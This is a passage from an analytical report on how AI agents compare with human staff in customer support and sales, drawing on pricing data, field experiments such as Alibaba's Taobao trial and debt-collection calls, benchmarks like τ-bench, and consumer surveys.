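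Faster service can also raise the resolution rate by bringing in new enquiries. Eggemeier said he had contacted companies about ten times in the past week, more than in the whole of the previous year, because AI makes service instant. Suppose a firm gets 100 enquiries a week, of which the AI agent settles 40 and staff settle 60. If faster service brings in 200 more easy enquiries and the AI agent settles them all, its resolution rate rises from 40% to 80%, but staff still have 60 enquiries to deal with.

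### Could a resolution come to cost more than a person?

Early buyers of Intercom's AI agent, Fin, paid less than it cost to provide. When Intercom set the price at $0.99 per resolution, it expected each one to cost $1.21, according to Rike and Buchanan. They quote its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, as saying that the company "actually took a hit on each resolution at the start". McCabe says that Fin later reached profit margins typical of software.

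A seller's cost per resolution is its cost per conversation divided by the resolution rate, because the seller pays for the failed conversations too. If each conversation costs $0.30 to run and the AI agent resolves 25% of them, each resolution costs $1.20. At 60%, it costs $0.50, even if computing gets no cheaper. A higher resolution rate is one way a loss like Intercom's could turn into a profit. But harder enquiries take longer conversations and more computing, which could raise the seller's cost, and sellers may raise prices once clients have let their staff go.

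New Bearings attributes to McKinsey, a consultancy, the claim that an AI resolution costs $0.62 and a human one $7.40. But $0.62 is below every list price in the table and may leave out the seller's profit, and $7.40 is high for a contact that an offshore provider handles. If an offshore contact costs $1.50, a firm paying Zendesk's pay-as-you-go price spends $0.50 more on each AI resolution than on an offshore contact. Whether AI is cheaper than staff therefore depends on which staff it would replace. A firm might also pay more for an AI agent that answers at once, at any hour and in any language.

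### How much money goes to products that replace the conversation?

Sales of AI agents are growing very fast from a small base. New Bearings reports that Fin's annual revenue passed $100 million in May 2026, about four and a half times the figure a year earlier, and that Fin was handling two million issues a week. At the list price of $0.99 each, that many issues would bring in $103 million a year, which suggests that clients pay close to the list price. Sierra, a start-up that sells AI agents to large companies, reached $100 million in annual revenue within seven quarters of its launch, and investors valued it at $15.8 billion in May 2026. They valued its rival Decagon at $4.5 billion in January.

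Valuations reflect what investors expect firms to buy later, and those investors profit if others come to share their expectations. Revenue is better evidence, and so far it is small compared with what firms spend on staff. The US has about 2.67 million customer service representatives with median pay of $44,770, so they cost roughly $120 billion a year before benefits. Fin and Sierra together bring in at least $200 million. If each $0.99 of that pays for a contact that would have taken $5 of staff time, their AI agents replace about $1 billion of human work, which is less than 1% of the US total. The US share is even smaller because some of their clients are in other countries.

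Growth in spending on AI assistance is harder to measure than growth in spending on AI agents. Sellers often include assistance in the seat fee or offer it as an add-on to that fee, so its revenue is mixed with ordinary software subscriptions. When sellers charge per resolution for an AI agent, they have a separate figure to announce. Fast growth in sales of AI agents therefore doesn't show that firms are choosing them over AI assistance, and many firms probably buy both.

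### Does payment by result mean that firms want full automation?

Under most of these contracts, a client pays up to $2 for a conversation that the AI agent finishes and nothing for one it escalates. An escalated conversation can still be useful, since the AI agent may already have found the order and worked out the problem. The client gets that help without a separate charge, though under a seat-based plan the seat fee may already cover it. These prices may therefore be weaker evidence than they appear that firms value finished tasks far more than partial help.

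Distrust could also explain these contracts. A firm that has never used an AI agent doesn't know whether it will resolve 20% of conversations or 60%, and the seller probably has a better idea. Charging only for results works like a warranty, which a seller with a poor product couldn't afford to offer for long. A firm that knew its resolution rate would be 60% should be equally happy to pay $0.99 per resolution or about $0.59 per conversation. If it expected 80%, it would prefer to pay per conversation. Buyers who insist on paying by result are therefore probably unsure of the rate or expect a low one.

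The two explanations lead to different predictions about renewals. After a year, a client has its own data on how often the AI agent succeeds and no longer needs much of a warranty. If distrust was the main reason, experienced clients should start asking for a lower price per conversation or a flat fee. If they want finished tasks, they should keep paying for results and give the AI agent a wider range of enquiries. Clients on the Unlimited plan pay for a solved problem even when their own staff solved it, so the number of these clients will be weak evidence of whether firms prefer AI agents to staff. The share of their outcomes that AI produces alone would be good evidence.

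## How do AI agents compare with staff in customer support?

A firm that pays for its AI agent by result learns how many conversations the agent closed, but not whether a representative would have served the same customers better. Finding that out requires sending similar customers to each and comparing the results. The best such comparison for an AI agent comes from Taobao. Researchers have also made several comparisons for AI tools that assist staff, which are relevant because a firm that turns down an AI agent can still give its staff these tools.

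### What AI assistance adds

In the best-known study, now largely out of date, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,179 support workers at a business software company in 2020 and 2021 as it gradually gave them an assistant built on an OpenAI GPT model. Staff with the tool resolved 14% more issues an hour. They finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once and solved a slightly larger share of the problems. Newcomers gained most, and the most experienced staff gained very little. With the assistant, staff with two months' experience did as well as unassisted staff with more than six months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the software spread the best staff's habits to the others. Customers also asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new staff quit.

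In early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen support representatives, and the gains were much smaller. Ni and colleagues compared 2,895 representatives with the assistant and 3,045 without it, all in their first year in the job. Those with it took about 8% less time to identify the customer's problem, but the whole chat was only about 1% shorter. Ratings were 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale, and customers were just as likely to come back about the same problem within three days. The assistant could suggest what to say, but Alibaba's procedures still limited what a representative could offer.

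The type of work probably explains much of the difference. The software company's customers brought technical faults that took 40 minutes on average, so assistance could speed up a lot of diagnosis. Taobao chats lasted about eight minutes, and staff used a suggestion in only about a fifth of them. For a shop with short, routine chats, the 15% gain in the earlier cost comparison is probably too high. If assistance saves only 1% of a $5 contact, the $0.05 saving doesn't cover a tool that costs $0.10 a contact. An AI agent then only has to cost less than unaided staff, and on the same figures it does once it resolves a third of contacts.

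Ni and colleagues also found that the assistant made the best representatives perform worse. They split staff into five groups by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points in the bottom group and lowered them by 0.28 points in the top group, where repeat contacts also rose by 0.9 percentage points. This may be because top staff who used the assistant spent more time away in other customers' chats and replied more slowly.

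The size of these effects is open to doubt, though. Ratings for bottom-group staff who had the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, and this rise is almost exactly the estimated effect. Similar staff without the assistant must therefore have hardly improved. That is odd, because some people land in the bottom group through bad luck, and their ratings should recover with or without AI.

AI can also help staff through their trainers, rather than on their own screens. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied the call centre of a large European asset manager, where trainers meet each representative about every two weeks. The trainers used to pick three calls to review. In 2023, the trainers of two of the five teams began to receive a software analysis of every call, covering its topic, the time on hold and the way the representative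 spoke. Calls in those two teams got about 10% shorter, with a fall of 17% for newer staff and 7% for longer-serving staff.

However, staff didn't handle more calls on an average day, because they can only answer the calls that come in. On a quiet day the firm saves money only if it schedules fewer people. The evidence is also limited, despite the 187,839 calls, because only two teams got the new feedback and something else may have changed in one of them.

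*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long randomised experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 representatives and more than 250,000 chats. Staff with AI-suggested replies answered 22% faster and sent more messages, which scored higher for empathy. For brand-new representatives, the estimated cut in response time was about 70%. The suggestions helped when customers wanted to cancel a subscription, which is similar to a sales conversation. They did little for customers with repeat complaints about problems such as late deliveries, because better wording doesn't solve the underlying problem.

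Zhang and Narayandas also looked at customers who reached a representative after a chatbot had failed them. When the representative replied very quickly, these customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved their mood. A firm that puts an AI agent in front of staff who have AI assistance may therefore lose some of the benefit of that assistance. The Harvard Business School AI Institute concludes that firms should resist replacing staff, but the experiment compared staff who had AI suggestions with staff who didn't, so it can't show how an AI agent would have done.

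### The Taobao test

In August 2024 Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 representatives to supervise its AI agent on standardised requests and handle all their other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. Standardised requests were a small part of the 680,676 chats in the study. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed between the first half of the month, before the trial, and the second.

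On the standardised requests, chats got about 15% shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, which is a large fall given the platform's average of 3.57. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days, which averaged 43% across all chats, rose by 2.3 percentage points. This rise could have been chance, but when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, it was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The AI agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

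To find out where things went wrong, Wang and colleagues paired each chat that the AI agent started with a similar one that a person handled throughout. They matched the chats on topic, customer history, the tone of the first message and the representative's past results.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | no clear change | down 0.86 |
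| Escalated, request beyond the AI agent | 44% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Representative stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | down 3 points (weak evidence) | down 0.52 |
| Escalated, customer frustrated | 9% | 50% longer | up 6 points | down 0.93 |

The paper's 64.6% for the top row is a logarithmic estimate written as a percentage without conversion. The table converts all the lengths to true percentages.

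Most of the fall in ratings came from chats that the AI agent finished alone. Weighting each row by its share gives an overall fall of 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 that Wang and colleagues measured, and the top row accounts for about two-thirds of it. A seller would bill these chats as resolutions, and the customers came back no more often than those a person had helped, but they gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the AI agent's way of communicating, though some customers may have disliked dealing with software. Customers rated only about one chat in six.

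In Alibaba's two experiments, AI assistance for staff made customers slightly happier but saved hardly any time. The AI agent removed whole chats from the staff's workload, but the customers it served were less satisfied. A firm could reasonably accept the lower ratings if it cares mainly about solving problems, but perhaps not if it relies on repeat business.

### Why some handovers failed

Escalation worked well when the AI agent couldn't handle the request. The monitoring program usually detected these requests early, while the customer was still fairly calm, and the representative could focus on the problem. These chats took about a fifth longer, but customers rated them as highly as chats a person handled from the start.

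With frustrated customers, the program usually reacted late, after several exchanges that had led nowhere. The representatives who took over sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. They showed initiative, such as offering an explanation or following up, in 44% of chats, compared with 58% after a technical escalation. They sounded just as sympathetic. Wang and colleagues suggest that staff put less effort into chats they think they can't save. But the difference in effort is about one message per chat, so the late start probably matters more.

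The comparison may also exaggerate the damage. Wang and colleagues could match chats only on what Alibaba knew when each one began. The chats in which customers later lost patience had gone badly, while the matched chats include many that went well. Some of the frustrated customers would have lost patience with a person too. For the chats that the AI agent finished alone, the bias should favor the agent, because those went well enough that nobody stepped in, which makes their low ratings more striking.

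Representatives who stepped in without an alert tended to do so early, and their chats went better than those the program escalated because the customer was frustrated. This supports watching AI agents more closely, but watching takes staff time, which the firm hoped to save. Wang and colleagues consider having a separate group of staff who only supervise. These supervisors might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with annoyed customers and gradually forget how to do the ordinary work. Alibaba could also train the program to detect frustration earlier.

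The earlier cost comparison assumed that a handover takes 20% more staff time than a normal contact, but the true figure may be lower. After a technical escalation, the representative and the customer exchanged about 5.5 rounds of messages, compared with 7.2 in the average chat on the platform. Standardised requests may be easier than the average chat, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is not evidence that picking up a chat from the AI agent takes more work than starting a new one.

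Representatives who supervised the AI agent also did slightly better on the 94% of chats it was not involved in. Ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points, and the chats got about 2% shorter. Staff were slightly more attentive, spending six seconds less away from each chat, out of an average of 213. These chats outnumbered the standardised ones by sixteen to one, so their small gain offset the large loss on the standardised chats, and ratings across all chats did not change significantly. It is surprising that relief from so few chats helped this much, and the result needs repeating at another firm.

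### When a new AI agent sends staff more work

An AI agent doesn't always reduce the number of requests that reach staff. *Replacing Rule-Based Bots with AI Agents* (K R, Kausikan and colleagues, 2026) studied a global business software firm that replaced the simple chatbot at the front of its support service with an AI agent. More requests reached staff in the seven months after the change than in the seven months before. Staff did more troubleshooting and, after a settling-in period, resolved their cases better.

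These early findings come from a before-and-after comparison, so the rise may be due to new customers or a faulty update. But the AI agent could also have caused it. A simple chatbot can keep customers away from staff by frustrating them until they give up, whereas an AI agent that recognises a real fault passes it on. If the firm judged the change only by the share of requests that never reached a person, the change would look like a failure, even if more customers got their problems fixed.

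### What AI agents can do in 2026

Alibaba's AI agent dates from May 2024. Field experiments take a year or two to publish, so most evidence on newer systems comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers run on many models.

The best-known benchmark for customer service is τ-bench, which the start-up Sierra launched in June 2024. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as exchanging one item in an order. The AI agent has to talk to the customer, follow a written policy and make the right changes in a shop's or an airline's database. It passes only if the database ends up exactly right and its replies include everything the customer needed to know (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). A second version, τ²-bench, added telecoms support, where the customer also has to do some of the steps. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), success rates fell by 18 to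 25 percentage points when the AI agent had to guide the customer instead of acting alone.

By early 2026 the best text models passed about 85% of the tasks. Customers with the same request should also get the same answer, so τ-bench measures the chance that an AI agent passes the same task on every one of several attempts. If attempts were independent, an agent that passes 85% of the time would pass four in a row only 52% of the time.

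Phone calls are harder than chats for AI agents. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 of these tasks into simulated calls and tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. With clear American speech and no noise, the models passed between 31% and 51% of the tasks. With varied accents, background noise, interruptions and poor phone lines, they passed between 26% and 38%. A small error early in a call can make the later steps fail. For example, an AI agent that mishears a name can't verify the caller. In one call, the AI agent stopped mid-sentence to answer a remark the caller had made to someone else. Accents did the most harm, though the effect varied by company. They lowered xAI's score by 38% from its level on clear speech and hardly affected Google's.

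These results were soon out of date. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Of that 37-point gain, 29 points came in about two months, when xAI released a voice model that could reason during the call. In October, Riley (2026) reported in SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, that Grok Voice 3.0 had overtaken OpenAI's and Google's models on an index that ranks voice models.

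Voice models already do very well on simpler calls. The *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks them by which ones people prefer and lists how often each completes the task, using sample calls such as a new patient booking a dental appointment. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7% of its tasks but ranked ninth for preference, while the most popular model, from Google, completed 74.6%. As on Taobao, how much people like a conversation is a poor guide to whether it solved the problem, so a firm that chose its AI agent by popularity alone could end up with one that fails a quarter of the time. The Grok model cost $4.80 an hour in August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so an eight-minute call would cost about $0.64.

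On harder tests, even the best AI agents still fail about half the time or more. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* reports scores on customer support at a simulated bank, where the AI agent has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of internal documents before acting. At the start of December 2026, the best model scored 51.3%, about twice the best score when Sierra's researchers introduced the test earlier that year. The next two models scored within a point of it.

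In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), researchers at the simulation company Veris AI tested fourteen voice systems on simulated calls to an energy supplier. Each caller had several requests, and the systems completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of the calls. A television in the background disrupted most of the systems. They failed at changing the account more often than at checking the caller's identity, and the simulated callers often accepted a wrong result without noticing. A real client whose contract counts a customer's silence as a resolution would pay for many of those failures.

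Scores on these tests range from 17% to 95%, and much of the difference comes from the difficulty of the tasks. A firm whose customers mostly want to book or reschedule appointments can expect far better results than a bank.

### What a simulated customer leaves out

*Lost in Simulation* concludes that language models are unreliable substitutes for human customers in these tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared people with language models in the customer's role on 165 τ-bench tasks and found that the two behaved differently. A simulated customer also has no money at stake, doesn't take its business elsewhere, and can't get angry in the way that did so much damage on Taobao.

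Sierra lists further gaps in its voice test. All the calls are in English, and a speech generator produces the accents. The simulated caller reads a transcript of what the AI agent says instead of listening to it. The test also doesn't score how natural the AI agent sounds, so a voice that callers find irritating would not lower the agent's score.

A benchmark also comes with its policy and database connections already in place, whereas a mistake in a firm's own set-up can make a good model give bad answers. But researchers design many of the tasks to be difficult. The shop customers in *τ-Voice* often have several requests in one call or change their minds halfway through, while many real customers only want to know where their parcel is. A firm's resolution rate could therefore be higher or lower than the 85% pass rate.

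These scores also compare AI agents with each other, not with staff. Staff fail at this work too. On Taobao, 43% of chats, nearly all handled by staff, led to another contact about the same problem within a week. Nobody can tell whether an AI agent that fails 15% of τ-bench tasks is better or worse than a typical representative until representatives take the same test.

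## Can AI agents sell as well as people?

Selling is easier to measure than support because the customer either buys or doesn't. Researchers have compared AI with staff in loan offers and online shopping, and in debt collection, which also depends on persuading people to pay.

### Scripted callers

The best-known experiment predates modern language models. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a person. The tightly scripted calls offered a loan renewal. When the chatbot didn't say it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it said so at the start, purchases fell by about 80%, which implies it sold slightly less than inexperienced staff.

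The chatbot was just as competent after the announcement, but customers became curt, ended the call sooner, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker when the chatbot identified itself later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before. Far more people have used AI since then, so an early announcement, which some laws require, may reduce sales less now.

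A request to pay an overdue debt is much less welcome than an offer to renew a loan on good terms. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares AI and staff at collecting overdue debts. Each month, a Chinese online lender randomly selected a tenth of its larger loans whose borrowers were late for the second time. AI called half of these borrowers from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and staff took over on the sixth. Staff called the other half throughout. The table shows how much of the overdue money each group had repaid, across 147,424 loans.

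| Days after the due date | AI first, then staff | Staff throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% |

AI collected a third less from borrowers than staff did on the first day of calls, and 24% less over the four days it made them. Staff then took over the calls and closed most of the gap, but a difference of about 1% remained a year later. Borrowers who started with AI were also more likely to miss their next monthly payment (62.7% against 60.4%) and slightly more likely to miss the twelfth.

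Borrowers first called by new staff also initially paid less, but they caught up, so Choi and colleagues suspect that AI contact itself does some harm. They add that even new staff collected far more than AI, so a person as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting damage.

Most of the difference seems to come from the conversations. On the first call that a borrower answered, AI talked for 28 seconds on average and staff for 47. AI got 44% of borrowers to promise to pay, and staff got 65%. Among borrowers who promised AI they would pay, 34% paid the same day, compared with 54% of those who promised a person. Borrowers may feel less bound by a promise to a machine. AI also waited longer between calls, but Choi and colleagues estimate that this explains less than a fifth of its shortfall on the first day.

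The lender saved on wages, but less than it lost in repayments. The study's figures imply that, on the average overdue payment of 1,523 yuan (about $215), starting with AI lost the lender about 10 yuan in repayments and saved it about 5 yuan in pay. This leaves out the costs of software and of recruiting and managing callers. On very small debts of around $42, AI did about as well as staff once staff pay was counted.

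These AI callers were much cruder than today's AI agents. They sorted what borrowers said into one of seven categories and answered from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. A current voice model would handle the conversation far better, though a borrower might still find it easier to break a promise to software than to a person. This matters less in most sales, because customers have no obligation to buy, but it could matter when a salesperson relies on a commitment, such as a customer's agreement to attend a meeting.

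### Shoppers who ask first

An AI agent has less persuading to do when the customer starts the conversation. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one on a large cross-border online retail platform. In September and October 2023, shoppers who asked a question before buying reached either an AI agent or an automatic message saying that customer service was unavailable. Among 44,614 shoppers, sales were 16.3% higher with the AI agent. More shoppers bought something, but buyers didn't spend more. They returned goods no more often, and their reviews were, if anything, slightly better.

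Outperforming a message that refuses help is easy, so Fang and colleagues also compared the AI agent with staff, and with a combination in which the AI agent escalated whatever it couldn't resolve to staff. The averages in this table are calculated from the differences they report.

| What the shopper got | Sales per shopper | Share who bought |
|---|---|---|
| A message that no help was available | $1.69 | 6.0% |
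| Staff | $1.89 | 7.4% |
| AI agent | $1.96 | 7.4% |
| AI agent, with escalation to staff | $2.11 | 7.8% |

The AI agent sold 3.7% more than staff, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are consistent with anything from about 6% less to 14% more, so the agent probably sold close to what staff did, but the experiment was too small to establish that they were equal. The AI agent with escalation sold 11.5% more than staff alone, but this result is only borderline significant.

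The table also suggests why the platform didn't normally offer help before a purchase. Staff added about $0.20 of sales per shopper, only part of which is profit, while a chat with an offshore representative might cost $1.50. The platform kept its limited staff for customers who had already bought. An AI agent that costs a few cents a chat can make help before a purchase worthwhile, and staff lose no work because they weren't providing it.

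The platform's other experiments also suggest that AI helped most where people had done little. When the platform added AI-written descriptions to product pages, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose existing description had fewer than 50 words, but didn't change for products with longer descriptions. When AI rewrote sellers' titles for Google advertisements, the estimated effect on sales was negative, though not significant. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model, which had no special training in advertising, left out words that shoppers search for.

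Three of the five researchers worked for the platform or advised it. But they report failures as well as successes, and a company wouldn't choose to advertise that an AI agent only matched human staff. The test is also more than three years old, and a current model would probably do better.

### A trial on 100 websites

In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, an AI sales agent, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Javo runs on an openly available model that Javo's maker trained further on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to no agent, or to an agent with the same chat window and tools that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 sites that already had staff answering live chats, some visitors reached those staff instead.

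On the 20 sites, 11.26% of the visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or leave their details as serious enquirers, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. Javo told visitors at the start that it was an AI. Customers rated Javo 4.42 out of 5 and staff 4.43. Javo cost $0.06 a conversation and staff cost $3.40, so each successful conversation cost about $0.53 with Javo and $30 with staff. If these results are right, a firm could replace its online sales staff and lose almost no sales.

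There are good reasons to doubt them. Tannenbaum founded and runs the company behind Javo. According to the paper, the study had no independent statistical review and was not registered, meaning that no public record of the plan was made before the data came in. Yet one of the paper's appendices is titled "Deviations from the Registered Plan".

The paper also gives two different margins for judging whether Javo is "non-inferior" to staff, meaning worse by no more than an amount chosen in advance. The margin is 10% in the design section and 7% in the results, and the paper doesn't explain why. Javo passes either way, since the estimated difference runs from 5% worse to 6% better, but a margin protects against wishful analysis only if it is fixed beforehand.

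The revenue figures are harder to believe. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, and by 16.9% compared with the GPT-5.2 agent. If sites earned $100 without an agent, they would have earned $110 with Javo and about $94 with the GPT-5.2 agent, so adding a competent assistant that answers questions would have cost them about 6% of their revenue. The margins of error are wide enough that the GPT-5.2 agent may not have reduced revenue, but in that case at least one of the two published figures is far from the true value.

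The 16.9% rise in revenue is also too large for the number of people who chatted. Both agents looked identical until a visitor typed something, and only 8% of visitors did. Javo's success rate among them was 21.6% higher. If buyers spent similar amounts with each agent, that 8% would have to bring in nearly four-fifths of revenue for the total to rise by 16.9%. The paper's planning assumptions imply that visitors who chat make up about 29% of buyers, which would give a rise of about 6%. Tannenbaum had predicted 1% to 4%. Javo may have sold more expensive goods, but it would have had to sell a lot of them to account for the difference.

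Another weakness of the comparison with staff is that it covers only visitors who chose to chat. The two chat windows looked different, and 8.1% of visitors offered Javo started a conversation, against 5.8% of those offered staff, so the customers who chatted with Javo may have differed from those who chatted with staff. The paper describes two planned checks for this, but its results section discusses neither.

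The cost comparison also overstates Javo's advantage, because the $0.06 covers computing and monitoring but not the fee a client would pay. At a normal price of $0.99 a conversation, the cost per successful conversation would be about $8.80, still less than a third of the cost with staff. So the savings could be large if AI agents sell as well as staff. The Javo trial is weak evidence that they do, but it agrees with the retail platform's result, which came from a much more careful experiment with a much older model.

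### Handling objections

A shopper who asks a question may need only an answer, but other customers need persuading. Tannenbaum describes SalesLLM, a benchmark that tests models on simulated customers. In Chinese, the strongest of the 15 models matched junior and mid-level salespeople but not experts. In the English version, however, scores from one simulated customer correlated only weakly (0.24) with scores from another.

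A test with people playing the customers also found AI weakest at persuasion. For *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) built a phone agent at Amity, an AI company, and wrote its instructions from recordings of the best human sales calls. An actor played a cooperative customer, a sceptical one who cared about price, and an annoyed one, once with a salesperson and once with the AI agent. Seven evaluators scored the recordings without knowing which calls used the AI agent.

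The AI agent opened the call and explained the product as well as the salespeople did, but it was worse at answering objections and steering the customer towards a sale. This was partly because its instructions stressed politeness so heavily that it let customers ramble, where a salesperson would have brought them back to the point. After the researchers rewrote the instructions and trained the model further, its scores for answering objections and steering towards a sale rose by about 20%. It still did slightly worse than the salespeople with the most difficult customer.

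Nobody in this test was spending their own money, and Amity was evaluating its own product, though blind scoring reduces the risk of bias. Voice models have also improved a great deal since September 2025. The agent still improved quickly, and much of the improvement came from editing its instructions, which any firm can do. The gap is therefore a poor reason for a firm to assume that it will always need people to handle objections.

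### AI finds the lead and a person closes

Firms can split a sale between AI agents and people. In one of Amity's sample sets of instructions, the AI agent rings businesses about a new telephone system, finds out which are interested, and books a visit from a consultant. According to the instructions, the call is not meant to close the sale.

Jia, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*, split sales calls between an AI chatbot and human staff in an experiment with 3,144 prospective customers of a telemarketing company that sold credit cards. The chatbot handled the scripted opening, which identified people who might want a card, and 40 salespeople then took over to persuade them. According to Temple University's summary of the paper, staff who had the chatbot's help answered 2.33 times as many questions that the script didn't cover,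 and they almost doubled the share of customers who took a card.

The best salespeople gained the most. They used the harder conversations to write new sales scripts, and their morale improved. Temple University's *Boosting Employee Creativity With AI* reports that less skilled staff gained little, and beginners told interviewers that they felt overwhelmed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse in technical support, where newcomers gained most. The AI assistant they studied gave newcomers better answers to the same questions, while in the telemarketing experiment AI took over the easy part of the job and left beginners with only the hard part. In the research review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) find that novices tend to gain more from language models on simple tasks, and that the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. A sales team that hands its opening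 calls to AI will probably want fewer beginners, and those it hires will have fewer easy calls to learn from.

AI can save sales staff a lot of time by making the opening calls, because most people on a sales list aren't interested. Suppose a firm has 10,000 names. It takes two minutes to find out whether each person is interested, 5% are, and each of those then needs a ten-minute pitch. Without AI, salespeople spend 20,000 minutes on the opening calls and 5,000 on pitches. If AI makes the opening calls, the firm needs 80% less of their time. It can cut its sales team by that much, or keep the team and work through a list five times as long.

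Outbound calls also suit AI because a badly handled call usually loses the firm only a customer it was unlikely to win anyway. But the lasting effect in the debt collection study suggests that bad calls may do harm that doesn't show up at once. In the example, the firm saves 333 hours, or about $8,300 if a salesperson costs $25 an hour. Suppose the calls put off 2% of the 9,500 people who weren't interested, and each of those 190 people would eventually have brought in $50 of profit. The firm then loses $9,500, which is more than it saved, and the loss wouldn't be reflected in the number of meetings the AI agent booked.

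With inbound enquiries, where the customer makes contact first, the AI agent's job is to work out who is worth a salesperson's time. Fifteen of the sites in the Javo trial sold services such as language courses, home repairs and freight, and on most of them the aim was to collect enquiries that the firm would accept as serious. On the three financial advice sites, the AI agent could explain the service and book a consultation but could not recommend a product. These firms handed customers over to staff at the point where mistakes become expensive. A customer can change a wrong appointment, but bad pension advice could cost them their savings and get the firm sued.

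The growth of sales outreach in Anthropic's API traffic shows that firms are trying AI in prospecting. But the traffic records can't show whether anyone replied to the emails, and the Amity test stopped before any real customer could buy. A booked meeting is also a poor measure of success, since many people who agree to one don't come, and many who come don't buy. Client renewals would be better evidence, because after a few months a client can count how many of the AI agent's leads became paying customers, and has good reason to cancel if few did.

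## How far do customers and the law limit replacement?

An AI agent that sells or solves problems about as well as a person can still lose a firm money if enough customers dislike it and leave. Laws can also limit replacement by giving customers a right to reach a person or by making firms liable for their software's mistakes.

### What customers say they want

In most surveys, a large majority of customers prefer a person. Gareiss, who runs the research firm Metrigy, reports that 84.7% of 503 consumers in its 2025–26 study preferred a person to an AI agent. In a February 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults, sponsored by the contact-centre software company 8x8, 83% preferred a person and 4% a chatbot or virtual agent, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. In December 2025, 79% of 2,017 US adults strongly preferred a person, according to SurveyMonkey's *Customer service trends & statistics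 for 2026*. That page also gives the preference as 70% among women and 60% among men, which can't average to 79%, so its figures need some caution.

Companies that sell automation report more favorable answers from consumers. Ballard's *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1* describes a survey of 5,000 US consumers by Verint, which sells automated customer service. Russell's *Survey: Consumers growing open to AI customer support agents* covers a survey of 2,077 US adults by Decagon, which sells AI agents. The surveys differed in their questions as well as their sponsors.

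| Survey | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metrigy | Person or AI agent? | 84.7% person |
| Metrigy | Person or AI agent, if either would solve the problem? | 80.1% person |
| SurveyMonkey | Person or AI, at equal speed and quality? | 14% of Gen Z and 11% of Millennials chose AI |
| Verint | Person or AI? | 61% person, 39% AI |
| Verint | If you prefer a person, would you switch to self-service that fully solved the problem? | 69% yes |
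| Decagon | Would you prefer AI if it met certain criteria, such as being faster, more accurate and more available? | 86% of people aged 18 to 44 said yes |

Gen Z and Millennials together are roughly the adults under 45, so SurveyMonkey and Decagon asked about the same age group, but 11–14% preferred AI in SurveyMonkey's poll and 86% did in Decagon's. Decagon asked which people would prefer if AI had every practical advantage. SurveyMonkey's question removed those advantages, so it measured only whether people like talking to software.

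Metrigy's and Verint's results differ for a similar reason. Adding Verint's 39% to the 69% of the others who would switch gives 81% who would use an AI that fully solved their problem, while 80% of Metrigy's respondents would still rather have a person. Both can be true because people accept things they don't prefer. Verint's question is probably more useful to a firm, since a customer who would rather have a person but is content with software doesn't cost the firm anything.

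Differences in question wording don't fully explain why the surveys disagree. When asked plainly whether they preferred AI or a person, 59% of Verint's younger adults favoured AI, compared with only 7% of people aged 16 to 24 in the 8x8 survey a year earlier. Younger people aren't simply moving towards AI either, since Verint found that the preference for a person had risen by 18% in a year among those aged 18 to 34. Ballard attributes that rise to AI that fails to finish the job.

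Preferences also depend on the problem. For a billing dispute, 85% of SurveyMonkey's respondents wanted a person and 5% wanted AI, but 59% were happy to use AI to return an item. *Consumers want AI speed and a human agent* (Recamara, 2026) reports that only 6% of people would rely on AI alone after an accident or for a major insurance claim. That survey came from the "Big I", a trade association of independent insurance agents, who have an interest in the answer. Still, mistakes in these contacts are mostly the ones that cost firms most, so many firms would keep people on them anyway.

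### What customers do

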